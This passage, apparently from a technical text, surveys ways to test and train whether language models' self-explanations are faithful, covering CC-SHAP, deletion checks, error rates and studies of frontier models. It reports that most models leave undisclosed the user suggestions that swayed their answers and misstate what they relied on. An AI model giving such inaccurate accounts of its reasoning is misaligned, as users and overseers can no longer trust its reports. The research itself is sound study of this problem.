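Averaging r(j, t) over the tokens of the answer gives one contribution for each input token, and averaging over the tokens of the explanation gives another. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and e:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ a(j)e(j) / √(Σⱼ a(j)² × Σⱼ e(j)²)

The cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to the explanation. The dot product is 0.30 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.29 and the product of the two vectors' lengths is √(0.46 × 0.42) = 0.44, so the score is 0.66.

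On three of the tasks that Parcalabescu and Frank used, scores for explanations written after the answer averaged between −0.19 and 0.25, depending on the model. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training in nearly every case. GPT-2 had the highest score for reasoning written before the answer, at 0.35, on a task where its accuracy was no better than chance. So a model can rely on the same words for its reasoning and its answer and still do the task badly.

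CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example and requires token probabilities. In repeated runs, its results varied much less than those of tests that depend on exactly what the explanation says. But the averaging gives every token of the explanation, including words such as "the", the same weight. Dividing by the total also removes the size of the effects, so an output token that barely depended on the input counts as much as one that depended on it heavily.

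The more basic limitation is that CC-SHAP does not check the explanation's content. If "superb" were the main contributor both to the label "positive" and to the sentence "I relied on the director's name", the score would be high even though the explanation would be false. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

A true explanation can also score badly. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's suggestion that had no effect on the model's answer, and the model writes, "I did not use the professor's suggestion". The model needed the suggestion in its input to write that sentence but not to give its answer, so the suggestion's contributions to the explanation and the answer differ, and CC-SHAP falls.

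## Testing claims that an input did or did not matter

"I did not use the professor's suggestion" is a yes-or-no claim, so an experimenter can check it without comparing two lists of scores. One method, the removal check, is to delete the units the model named and see whether the answer changes. The other, full labelling, is to use deletion to label every unit as influential or non-influential, then compare the labels with the units the model named. A removal check takes fewer runs, but it can miss an influential unit that the model left out of its explanation.

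### Removing what the model named

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy designed three such checks for *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and ran them on five chat models from 2023: two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, and one of Mistral. In each check, the model classifies a text, such as a film review, and then explains its label. The researchers change the text in line with the explanation and have the model classify the new version in a fresh session. They use a fresh session because the earlier messages had asked for the opposite label, and that alone might make the model switch.

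- **Counterfactual.** The researchers ask the model to edit the review, with as few edits as possible, so that its sentiment becomes the opposite. The explanation passes if the model gives the edited review the opposite label.
- **Feature attribution.** The model lists the most important words, and a program replaces each one with a marker that reads "REDACTED". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review.
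- **Redaction.** The model inserts the markers itself. The explanation passes on the same condition.

The classification prompt mentions that words may be missing and offers "unknown" as an answer, so the model does not have to guess. This method needs only the returned text and avoids the coarse written confidence scores that spoiled Huang and colleagues' comparison.

In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software engineering job. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would reverse its decision, the model changed the candidate's biology degree to one in computer science. The explanation passed the test because the model accepted the edited résumé in a fresh session.

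No kind of explanation was reliable for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals worked only on film reviews, and its word lists worked only on two other tasks, deciding whether one text follows from another and answering simple questions about where someone is. The location questions may have been easy to explain because only two words matter in each, a person and a place. Larger models generally did better, except for Falcon. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, so the original wording probably didn't cause its failures.

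These models are too old for the individual results to matter much now, but the checks have weaknesses that apply to any model. One is that an explanation can pass without identifying what mattered. Llama 2 70B was asked to make a negative film review positive with few edits. The reviewer had complained that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly seemed to be set in America. The model rewrote nearly the whole review and praised the "wild west atmosphere". The new version was clearly positive, so the explanation passed, but it does not show which words had made the original negative. A model could also pass the redaction check by blacking out everything, a possibility that Madsen, Chandar and Reddy acknowledge but did not observe.

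A model might also answer "unknown" because the text contains many redaction markers, regardless of which words they replaced. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy argue that the markers caused no problems, because redactions by the model and by the program gave similar results. This is weak evidence, since both methods put the same kind of marker in the text. Redacting an equal number of other words would be a better control.

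They also discarded every text that the model had misclassified, because a model that wrongly called a positive review negative could otherwise pass the counterfactual check without changing a word. This is sensible, but it leaves out explanations of wrong answers, which are often the ones people most need to check.

### Keeping or removing the named sentences

A more graded version of the removal check also tests whether the named text is enough on its own. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B a list of facts about a person and had them write a short biography. A model then scored how important each fact was to one sentence of the biography. When the model had written the biography itself, its scores were a self-explanation.

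The researchers had the model write the biography again, once from the selected facts alone and once from all the others. A separate model judged how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence. The score is the first result minus the second, so it combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better. For Gemma's own selections, the results were 0.714 and 0.425, for a score of 0.289.

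The table also shows the gaps when the researchers instead measured similarity to the closest sentence in the new biography. Rezaee and colleagues' ESCI is a small network that learns to predict which sentences matter. The version of LIME used here has the model regenerate its text from many altered prompts.

| Source of the selection | Llama, implication | Gemma, implication | Llama, similarity | Gemma, similarity |
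|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| The other of the two models | 0.083 | 0.143 | −0.015 | −0.074 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI beats self-explanations when the score is based on implication. Their results support this for Llama but not for Gemma, whose self-explanations had the largest gap of any method in the table. When they based the score on similarity instead, the gap for the same Gemma self-explanations was negative. A removal check can give opposite results for the same explanation depending on how the experimenter measures the change in the output.

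Comparing the two models is also a rough test of self-knowledge. Gemma's selections explained Gemma much better than Llama's selections did, but they also explained Llama slightly better than Llama's own did. The first result may therefore reflect Gemma's greater skill at picking relevant facts rather than self-knowledge.

The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. Keeping only two of fifteen facts will usually reproduce little of the biography, and removing them will usually change little. This probably explains why the random selections, which were sparse, had such negative scores. Anyone using the gap to compare self-explanations should hold the number of selected units constant.

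### Counting omissions and false attributions

In full labelling, deletion assigns every unit a label before the experimenter looks at the self-explanation. The model can then make two kinds of error. An omission is an influential unit that it did not name, and a false attribution is a non-influential unit that it did name. The error rates are

omission rate = omissions / all influential units

false-attribution rate = false attributions / all non-influential units

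Suppose an experimenter tests 100 units, and deletion shows that 40 are influential. The model names 12 of these 40 and 6 of the other 60.

| Deletion label | Named | Not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Non-influential | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The omission rate is 28/40 = 70% and the false-attribution rate is 6/60 = 10%. The model is right about 12 + 54 = 66 of the 100 units, so its accuracy is 66%. That is only six points above the 60% it would score by always answering "none", which is correct for all 60 non-influential units.

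Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight, however many units each contains:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (12/40 + 54/60) = ½ × (0.30 + 0.90) = 0.60

This equals 1 minus the average of the two error rates. Always saying "none" gives ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, and so does always naming the unit. Naming units at random also gives 0.50 on average, whatever the share of units named.

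A removal check on the same model would test only the 18 units it named. Removal changes the answer for 12 of them, so two thirds of the model's claims pass. The check doesn't test the other 82 units, which include the 28 influential units the model failed to name. A model that named only one influential unit and omitted the other 39 would get a perfect score.

Removing all the units an explanation names at once, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy do, catches some omissions. If the answer stays the same, something else in the input was enough to support it. But if the answer changes, the experimenter learns nothing about the remaining units. Suppose the doctor's model diagnoses angina only when the record includes both chest pain and an age above 60, but its explanation names only the chest pain. Deleting the chest pain changes the diagnosis, so the explanation passes even though it omits the patient's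 age.

Auditors are often looking for omissions. A model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is unlikely to falsely cite the applicant's ethnicity, but it could easily omit ethnicity even if it affected the decision. Balanced accuracy weights omissions and false attributions equally, so an auditor should also report the two error rates separately.

### Eleven frontier models and user suggestions

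Zhou and colleagues used full labelling to test eleven frontier models in October 2026. They used 1,708 questions, 891 on trivia and 817 on common misconceptions. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, in the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They prompted the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or saying "none". They labelled each suggestion by the rule that compares the answer with four new answers generated without the suggestion.

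| Model | Influential suggestions | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 237 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 298 | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 191 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
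| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine models named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them, so they usually presented a suggested answer as their own. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named 71% and 55% of influential suggestions, but they also named 65% and 23% of the non-influential ones. Newer and larger models did no better as a group. Claude Opus 5.5 adopted the fewest suggestions but named only 10% of those that influenced it.

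Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, which makes plain accuracy especially misleading. They influenced 126 of Claude Opus 5.5's roughly 3,400 answers, or about 4%. Its plain accuracy works out to about 95%, slightly below the 96% it would have scored by always writing "none". The imbalance also limits what a user can conclude from a disclosure. GPT-5.5 had the best balanced accuracy, but only about one in six of the suggestions it named had influenced its answer.

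The models wrote the required line in at least 98.9% of responses, so formatting errors do not explain the low scores. Zhou and colleagues also reread a sample of full responses whose last line named nothing, and found a disclosure elsewhere in at most 3% of the influential cases. Some responses mentioned the suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without stating that the answer depended on it.

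The wording of the instruction could explain some of the errors, because a model might take "information your answer depends on" to include anything it considered. When GPT-5 mini gave a different answer from the one suggested, it still named the suggestion about two thirds of the time. The rule counts these cases as false attributions, even if the suggestion prompted a correction. But GPT-5 mini also named 63% of the correct suggestions that it agreed with and did not need, so this reading does not explain all of its errors.

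Zhou and colleagues also tried a stricter instruction on three open models, asking them to name only information without which their answer would have been different. This changed how often the models named suggestions but barely improved their accuracy. Qwen3-14B, for example, named 78% to 97% of influential suggestions, depending on the question set, but also 44% to 46% of non-influential ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test the stricter instruction on the frontier models, which might do somewhat better with it.

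Whether a model discloses an influence also depends on where the information appears. Zhou and colleagues put answers in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's message. When the answer was labelled as an answer key for grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it in 92% of 40 influential cases and in none of the non-influential ones. When it was presented as neutral context, the model mentioned it in all of the influential cases and 96% of the non-influential ones. The model mentioned user suggestions in only 8% of influential cases. This pattern looks more like a tendency to credit certain sources than a general ability to recognise what an answer depended on.

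The nine models that rarely named suggestions also named a larger share of influential wrong suggestions (30%, pooled across the models) than of influential correct ones (13%). Perhaps a model is more likely to mistake a suggestion for its own knowledge when the suggestion is correct.

Disclosure is most useful when the answer agrees with the suggestion. In these cases, the frontier models again scored between 0.50 and 0.66, so even the best did little to help users tell whether it had agreed independently or deferred to the suggestion.

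### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Other studies have looked for disclosures in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Zhou and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models leave influential hints out of this reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, that study established influence through interventions, as deletion does, but did not count false attributions.

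Measuring only omissions can give a misleading ranking. GPT-5 mini had the lowest omission rate of the eleven frontier models, at 29%, so it would seem the most faithful in a test limited to influential suggestions. But it named non-influential suggestions almost as often as influential ones.

Results for reasoning also may not carry over to final answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning left out 20% of influential suggestions and mentioned 32% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final answers left out all of the influential suggestions, and their balanced accuracy was 0.50.

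The providers of the eleven frontier models hid the reasoning, so some of it may have contained acknowledgements of suggestions that the answers left out. The right fix depends on whether it did, because a model that already identifies the influence in its reasoning may only need to repeat this in its answer, while one that doesn't has to learn to detect the influence.

### Claims about text and images

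Models that accept both text and images allow a simpler version of full labelling, because there are only two units to remove. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for claims in two situations:

- The model had both inputs. It gave its answer and stated what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then removed each input in turn.
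- The model had only one input. It gave its answer, predicted the answer it would give with both inputs, and judged whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing one.

One task was to identify a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In two others, the text and image contained the same mathematical problem. One of these was to decide whether a function is even or odd, and the other was to find the maximum flow through a network. The fourth task used questions about driving, with two sets of three camera views in place of text and image.

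When given both inputs, the models claimed too often that one would have been enough. In 14.3% of the film genre cases, they claimed that neither the summary nor the poster alone would have led to the same answer. When the researchers removed each input, this was true in 38.0% of cases. In 88.3% of the network problems, the models claimed that either the text or the image alone would have been enough, but this was true in only 54.6%. The text and the image contained the same information, but the models evidently could not read both equally well.

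The next table gives the results for models that started with one input. The figures are medians over the ten models and the two possible starting inputs.

| Task | Predicted a different answer | Answer actually changed | Changed answers flagged as insufficient | Flags followed by a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% | 77.6% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
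| Network flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 100% |

The actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and starting input. In the other two, the missing input changed nothing. Javadov and colleagues conclude that models systematically underestimate the effect of missing information.

The predicted answers alone support this less than they seem to. Suppose a model labels a film "drama" from the summary. If it were also given the poster, it would answer "drama" 30% of the time and give seven other answers 10% of the time each. Its answer would probably change, but "drama" is still the best single prediction. So a model could know that its answer was unstable and still predict the same answer every time.

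The sufficiency judgements avoid this problem, because a model can call its input insufficient without guessing the new answer. On film genres, the models called their input insufficient for only 13.9% of the answers that later changed. The other 86.1% are much like omissions, since the models treated their input as sufficient when the missing input would have changed the answer.

Javadov and colleagues describe the flags as precise but too rare. The evidence for precision is weak on film genres, where the answer changed after 77.6% of flags but also in 70.1% of cases overall, so random flags would have done nearly as well. The difference is much larger on the driving questions, where the answer changed after 100% of flags and in 28.7% of cases overall, although there were only 55 questions.

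They also checked whether their prompt had caused the low predictions. It told the models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two of the models raised the median predicted change on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, however, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 cases. A strict definition of change did not explain the gap either, since ignoring small differences between lists of genres lowered the median rate of change only from 70.1% to 62.9%.

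The driving questions also show that a self-explanation can be right about something deletion misses. For each question, people had marked the camera view that contained the evidence. When a model claimed that one set of views would have been enough and the other would not, it picked the set with the marked view in 97.3% of cases. When deletion singled out one set, that set contained the marked view in 86.9% of cases. Deletion also failed to single out a set more often than the models' claims did, because both sets led to the original answer in 59.3% of cases. A model shown a red light in the front view can correctly name that view as its evidence, even if it would have guessed "stop" from the other three.

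## Training self-explanations on deletion results

Deletion can show whether one part of the input changed a model's answer, even though nobody can write down the full, correct explanation of that answer. A developer can therefore run deletions on thousands of prompts, turn the results into sentences and train the model to produce them. The trained model can then predict in one run a deletion result that would otherwise take several runs to measure, but its prediction can be wrong.

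### The recipe

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the recipe to teach models to predict the effect of removing a hint:

1. Take a multiple-choice exam question and add a hint that names one of the four options at random, such as "Hint: The answer is B".
2. Run the model with and without the hint, and record its most likely answer each time.
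3. Put the result into a template. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the sentence states that the output would change to C. If it answers C both times, the sentence states that the output would remain C.
4. Fine-tune a model on these sentences, which means continuing its training on new examples. Each example contains the question, the hint and a request to predict what would happen without the hint, followed by the correct sentence.
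5. Test the model on new questions, running the deletions on those as well.

The training minimises −log P(sentence | prompt), so it makes the correct sentence more probable.

The hint has to change the answer in some cases and not in others, because if it never did, the model could learn to score perfectly by always writing "unchanged". Li and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B a different hint from the one they gave Qwen3-8B. They told Llama that the answer to "the previous, unrelated question" was B.

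The training set had about 12,600 questions and the test set had 1,395. Each model learned to explain itself and, separately, to explain the other model. A statement is exactly right only if it is correct about both whether removing the hint changes the answer and what the answer is without the hint.

| Model explained | Model writing the statement | Exactly right | Correct answer without the hint | F1 for whether the answer changes |
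|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% | 0.444 |
| Qwen | Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% | 0.870 |
| Qwen | Llama, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% | 0.705 |
| Llama | Llama, untrained | 8.1% | 15.5% | 0.334 |
| Llama | Llama, trained | 63.8% | 75.3% | 0.742 |
| Llama | Qwen, trained | 56.7% | 67.8% | 0.713 |

Removing the hint changed untrained Qwen's answer in about two thirds of cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency to omit influences in most frontier models.

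### Privileged access

Each model learned to explain itself better than the other model learned to explain it. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internal processing to explain itself in a way another model cannot. They found the same pattern when they changed a model's internal values instead of its input. Qwen predicted the results exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama.

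The rival explanation is that a trained model learns which prompts tend to go with which deletion results. It might learn, for example, that hints change answers to obscure questions more often than answers to easy ones. Any model could learn such patterns from the training examples. They can explain Llama's score of 58.1% on Qwen's results, but not why Qwen scored 25 points higher on the same examples.

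Much of that gap could come from how easily each model can supply Qwen's answer without the hint, which the statement has to include, rather than from information about the hint's influence. Qwen can produce that answer by answering the question itself, while Llama has to predict it, including any mistakes Qwen would make.

Knowing that answer is also nearly enough to predict whether the hint mattered. About 25% of random hints name the answer Qwen would have given anyway. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in 929 of the 1,395 test cases, or 67%, so Qwen must have followed most of the other hints. If Qwen predicted a change whenever the hint differed from the answer it would have given anyway, it would be right in roughly 25% + 67% = 92% of cases. Its F1 score would be about 0.90, slightly above the 0.870 it reached after training.

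Llama's results are a better test of whether a model can detect influence, because the hint changed only 37% of Llama's answers. The same rule would give an F1 score of about 0.62, and Llama reached 0.742. However, Qwen reached 0.713 when it explained Llama, so Llama's advantage on this part of the task was only three points. The results are good evidence that a model can predict its own answers better than another model can, but much weaker evidence that it can better identify what influenced them.

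In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B represent. Llama 3 8B, a separate but very similar model, did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. A model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to depend on how closely the explaining model's internal processing matches that of the model being explained, so a very similar model can share the advantage.

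### Labels from an earlier checkpoint

Fine-tuning a model to explain its answers can change those answers. The labels describe the model before training, so a model that learns them perfectly may accurately explain the answers it gave then but not the ones it gives now.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the labels stay fixed but a second term in the training objective holds the model's behaviour close to the original:

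loss = −log P(statement | prompt) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence penalises changes in the probabilities of the model's answers, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Even with the penalty, some answers changed during training, so the original labels for those answers were no longer true of the current model. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answered A with a hint and B without it, but answers B in both cases after training. The original label is still that removing the hint would change the answer to B. A model that had only memorised which label goes with each prompt should still give that label.

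In most such cases, the trained model instead described its current behaviour. It did so in 79% of the disagreements on exam questions with hints and 63% of those on requests that the model might refuse, depending on the user's stated role. The rate was 82% on Reddit posts about personal conflicts, where the model judges whether the writer was in the wrong and the removable text is a system prompt. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

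Without the penalty, the model's statements instead matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its answers had also changed much more. During training on the hint task, they matched the original model's in about 54% of cases, against 86% with the penalty.

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires labels that are mostly true of the current model. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step and made a chosen share of them false. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true, but at 60% the statements became inaccurate for both the current and the original model. Training Qwen on Llama's labels also produced coupling to some extent, although the two models' labels agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's statements still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

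This account is incomplete. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, moved the model further from its original behaviour, but the advantage for current behaviour grew. Guo and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis.

Learned cues are a less plausible explanation for coupling than for Li and colleagues' results, because the cues in the training data point to the original behaviour. Another possible explanation remains, which is that the model's behaviour may have become easier to predict. Guo and colleagues checked this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy described the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the changed model described itself correctly in 88%.

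The researchers also trained a model to answer nonsense questions, such as one about "the Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases", without training it to explain its answers to them. On new nonsense questions, it correctly stated the effect of removing the hint 79.8% of the time. Its answers were arbitrary, so knowledge about the world could not have helped it predict them. But it followed the hint on these questions, so it only had to report what it would have answered without the hint. Like Qwen's results in the earlier study, this is evidence that the model can predict its own answers, but not that it can detect whether a hint influenced them.

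### Training the line that users read

Zhou and colleagues trained models to disclose influences in the answer itself, because users who ask a medical question don't usually ask what would happen if a hint were removed. In their method, CREDIT, the model first writes its reasoning, its answer and a final line naming the information it relied on. Their four-answer rule then labels that information as influential or non-influential, and a program corrects the final line and leaves the rest unchanged. If a suggestion was influential, the program names it in the new line and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it.

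Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, and two more training runs gave 0.87 and 0.90. Before training, its explanations omitted all the influential suggestions. Afterwards, they omitted 14% of them and falsely named 14% of the non-influential ones. Three other open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached 0.85 to 0.90.

The effect of training depended on where the corrected text appeared in the response. As the previous section described, training Qwen to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning left its final answer's score at 0.50. One possible cause was that the training examples still contained the model's old final lines, which usually named nothing. Zhou and colleagues excluded those lines from the training objective, but the score was still 0.50. After training on the final line alone, the model wrote no answer in 109 of 120 validation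 responses. Training on the answer and the final line together worked at least as well as training on the whole response.

Balanced accuracy also depended on the kinds of information in the training examples. The table compares Qwen3-8B after training on user suggestions alone and after the full CREDIT training, which also covered retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

| Information in the prompt | In full training | Untrained | Suggestions only | Full CREDIT |
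|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model much worse at reporting when it had relied on tool outputs. In 63 of 75 validation cases where a tool output had determined the answer, the model wrote that it had relied on nothing. It had apparently learned to choose between "your suggested answer" and "none".

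The gains from full training carried over to two of the three new kinds of information, metadata and claimed expertise, but not to notes in the system prompt. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the new information, the gains shrank to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise, so part of the improvement depended on the wording.

### Training on word deletions and attribution scores

A developer can also train a model to name the most influential word in a text. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* treats the word with the highest deletion score as the correct explanation, and deletes a word by replacing it with "[REDACTED]". An explanation passes the test if redacting the word it names changes the model's label.

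For short posts labelled by sentiment, training raised the pass rate from 12% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 26% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Training the models on the correct sentiment labels instead barely changed either pass rate, so extra practice at the task does not explain the improvement. Results on other tasks were mixed, and on news topics the smaller model's pass rate fell from 25% to 20%.

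A pass rate of 30% is close to that of the training labels, which passed 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Often no single word determines a post's sentiment, so even the word with the highest deletion score fails the test. When the trained models could name several words, their pass rates were 45% and 44%, about twice those of the untrained models. However, this comparison did not hold the number of words constant, and naming more words makes the test easier to pass.

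In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues trained models on whole lists of scores. Like CC-SHAP, their method compares the input tokens that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. They collected more than 85,000 answers from two Llama models, along with about 428,000 explanations, and computed the contributions with LIME and a form of integrated gradients.

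For each question, the model wrote five explanations. The researchers ranked them by the Spearman correlation between each explanation's attribution scores and the answer's. For one model and dataset, the correlation under LIME averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the best explanation over the worst, using direct preference optimization. This improved the correlation without lowering accuracy on the questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not improve the correlation as much.

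The improvement carried over to other question sets but not to the other attribution method. The models had therefore learned to write explanations that did well on one measure of input use, which does not check what the explanations claim. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods capture different notions of relevance. Their result also suggests that a trained model should not be tested only with the method that produced its training data.

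### Rewarding accurate disclosure

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own explanations, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) gave an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential phrase or left out a non-influential one, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers inserted phrases instead of deleting them, which gives the same kind of comparison in reverse. In one example, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", its explanation should mention that word. Other inserted phrases expressed a user's bias, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer.

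Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between influence and mention, which is 0 for a model that mentions phrases at random and 1 for a model that makes no errors. After reinforcement learning on random words, the correlation was 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For user biases, the highest correlation on the original kinds of questions was 0.664. Half of the test cases were influential, so if both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the model was right about 83% of the time.

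They also fine-tuned models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. These models learned to detect influence but still didn't mention it when they explained their answers. It is unclear how much better reinforcement learning did on user biases, because the reported scores are identical for the two kinds of training (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), even though they come from different tasks.

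Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve results on the other. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.178 on user biases, which Cheah and colleagues read as a sign that it had learned part of a general rule. Training Llama on user biases did not transfer to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

### What the baselines rule out

A high score shows that a model's statements predict deletion results on inputs like those in the test. Comparing the model with simpler ways of getting the same score can help show whether it does this by tracking its own processing or by learning cues in the prompt.

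| Baseline | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | Whether the model could already do the task | Qwen was exactly right in 8.9% of cases, against 83.4% after training |
| Another model trained on the same labels | Whether cues in the prompt are enough | Llama reached 58.1% when explaining Qwen |
| Training with shuffled statements | Whether learning the format is enough | Balanced accuracy of 0.50, against 0.86 for CREDIT |
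| Naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it | Whether agreement is enough | 0.76 to 0.89 overall, but 0.50 when the answer agrees with the suggestion |

The agreement rule, a baseline that needs no model, does nearly as well as CREDIT overall, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. CREDIT is better judged on answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule can do no better than chance. On these answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77.

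That rules out agreement as the only cue, but a model could still rely on how difficult the question is. If it doesn't know who wrote an obscure song and its answer matches the user's suggestion, the suggestion probably influenced the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer. They do not claim that the model introspects. They argue that such a claim would require cases where the dependence cannot be predicted from the supplied information.

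A correct prediction helps a user decide whether to trust a suggestion, however the model arrives at it. But the model's method matters when the cues it uses are no longer reliable. A model that judges influence by a question's difficulty would miss the influence of a persuasive document that had changed its answer to an easy question, and disclosure would be most valuable in such a case.

### The loss of independence

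Before a model is trained on deletion results, agreement between those results and its self-explanations is informative because the model was not trained to make them match. After that training, agreement on inputs similar to the training inputs mainly shows that the training worked. It is no longer independent evidence that the deletion results were the right thing to learn.

Suppose a hospital trains the doctor's model to explain itself, using labels from single deletions, and many records mention chest pain twice. Deleting one mention leaves the other, so the diagnosis stays the same and the labels mark both mentions as unimportant. The model learns to write that neither mention mattered, and single-deletion tests confirm this every time, even if the diagnosis depended on the chest pain.

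Training can also raise the score by changing the model's answers instead of its explanations. If a model starts to ignore the professor's suggestion, its old claim that it did not use the suggestion becomes true. Cheah and colleagues calculated influence from the original model's decisions, and they acknowledge that some of the measured gain may come from the trained model's decisions moving towards those old labels. They did not measure how far the decisions moved. A developer should report how often each input changes the answer before and after training, and compute new deletion labels for the trained model.

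The test needs to cover more than new questions in a familiar format. A model trained on user suggestions would have looked successful on thousands of new suggestions, even though its accuracy on tool outputs had fallen from 0.72 to 0.53. The developer needs to leave some kinds of information out of training, run deletions on them, and test other wordings, removal methods and combinations of units.

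The same applies after release, because users will supply kinds of information the developer did not anticipate. If the hospital connects the model to a laboratory database, the model may write that it relied on nothing even when a blood test decided the diagnosis. Running deletions on a random sample of the new cases would reveal the error and take much less computation than checking every answer.
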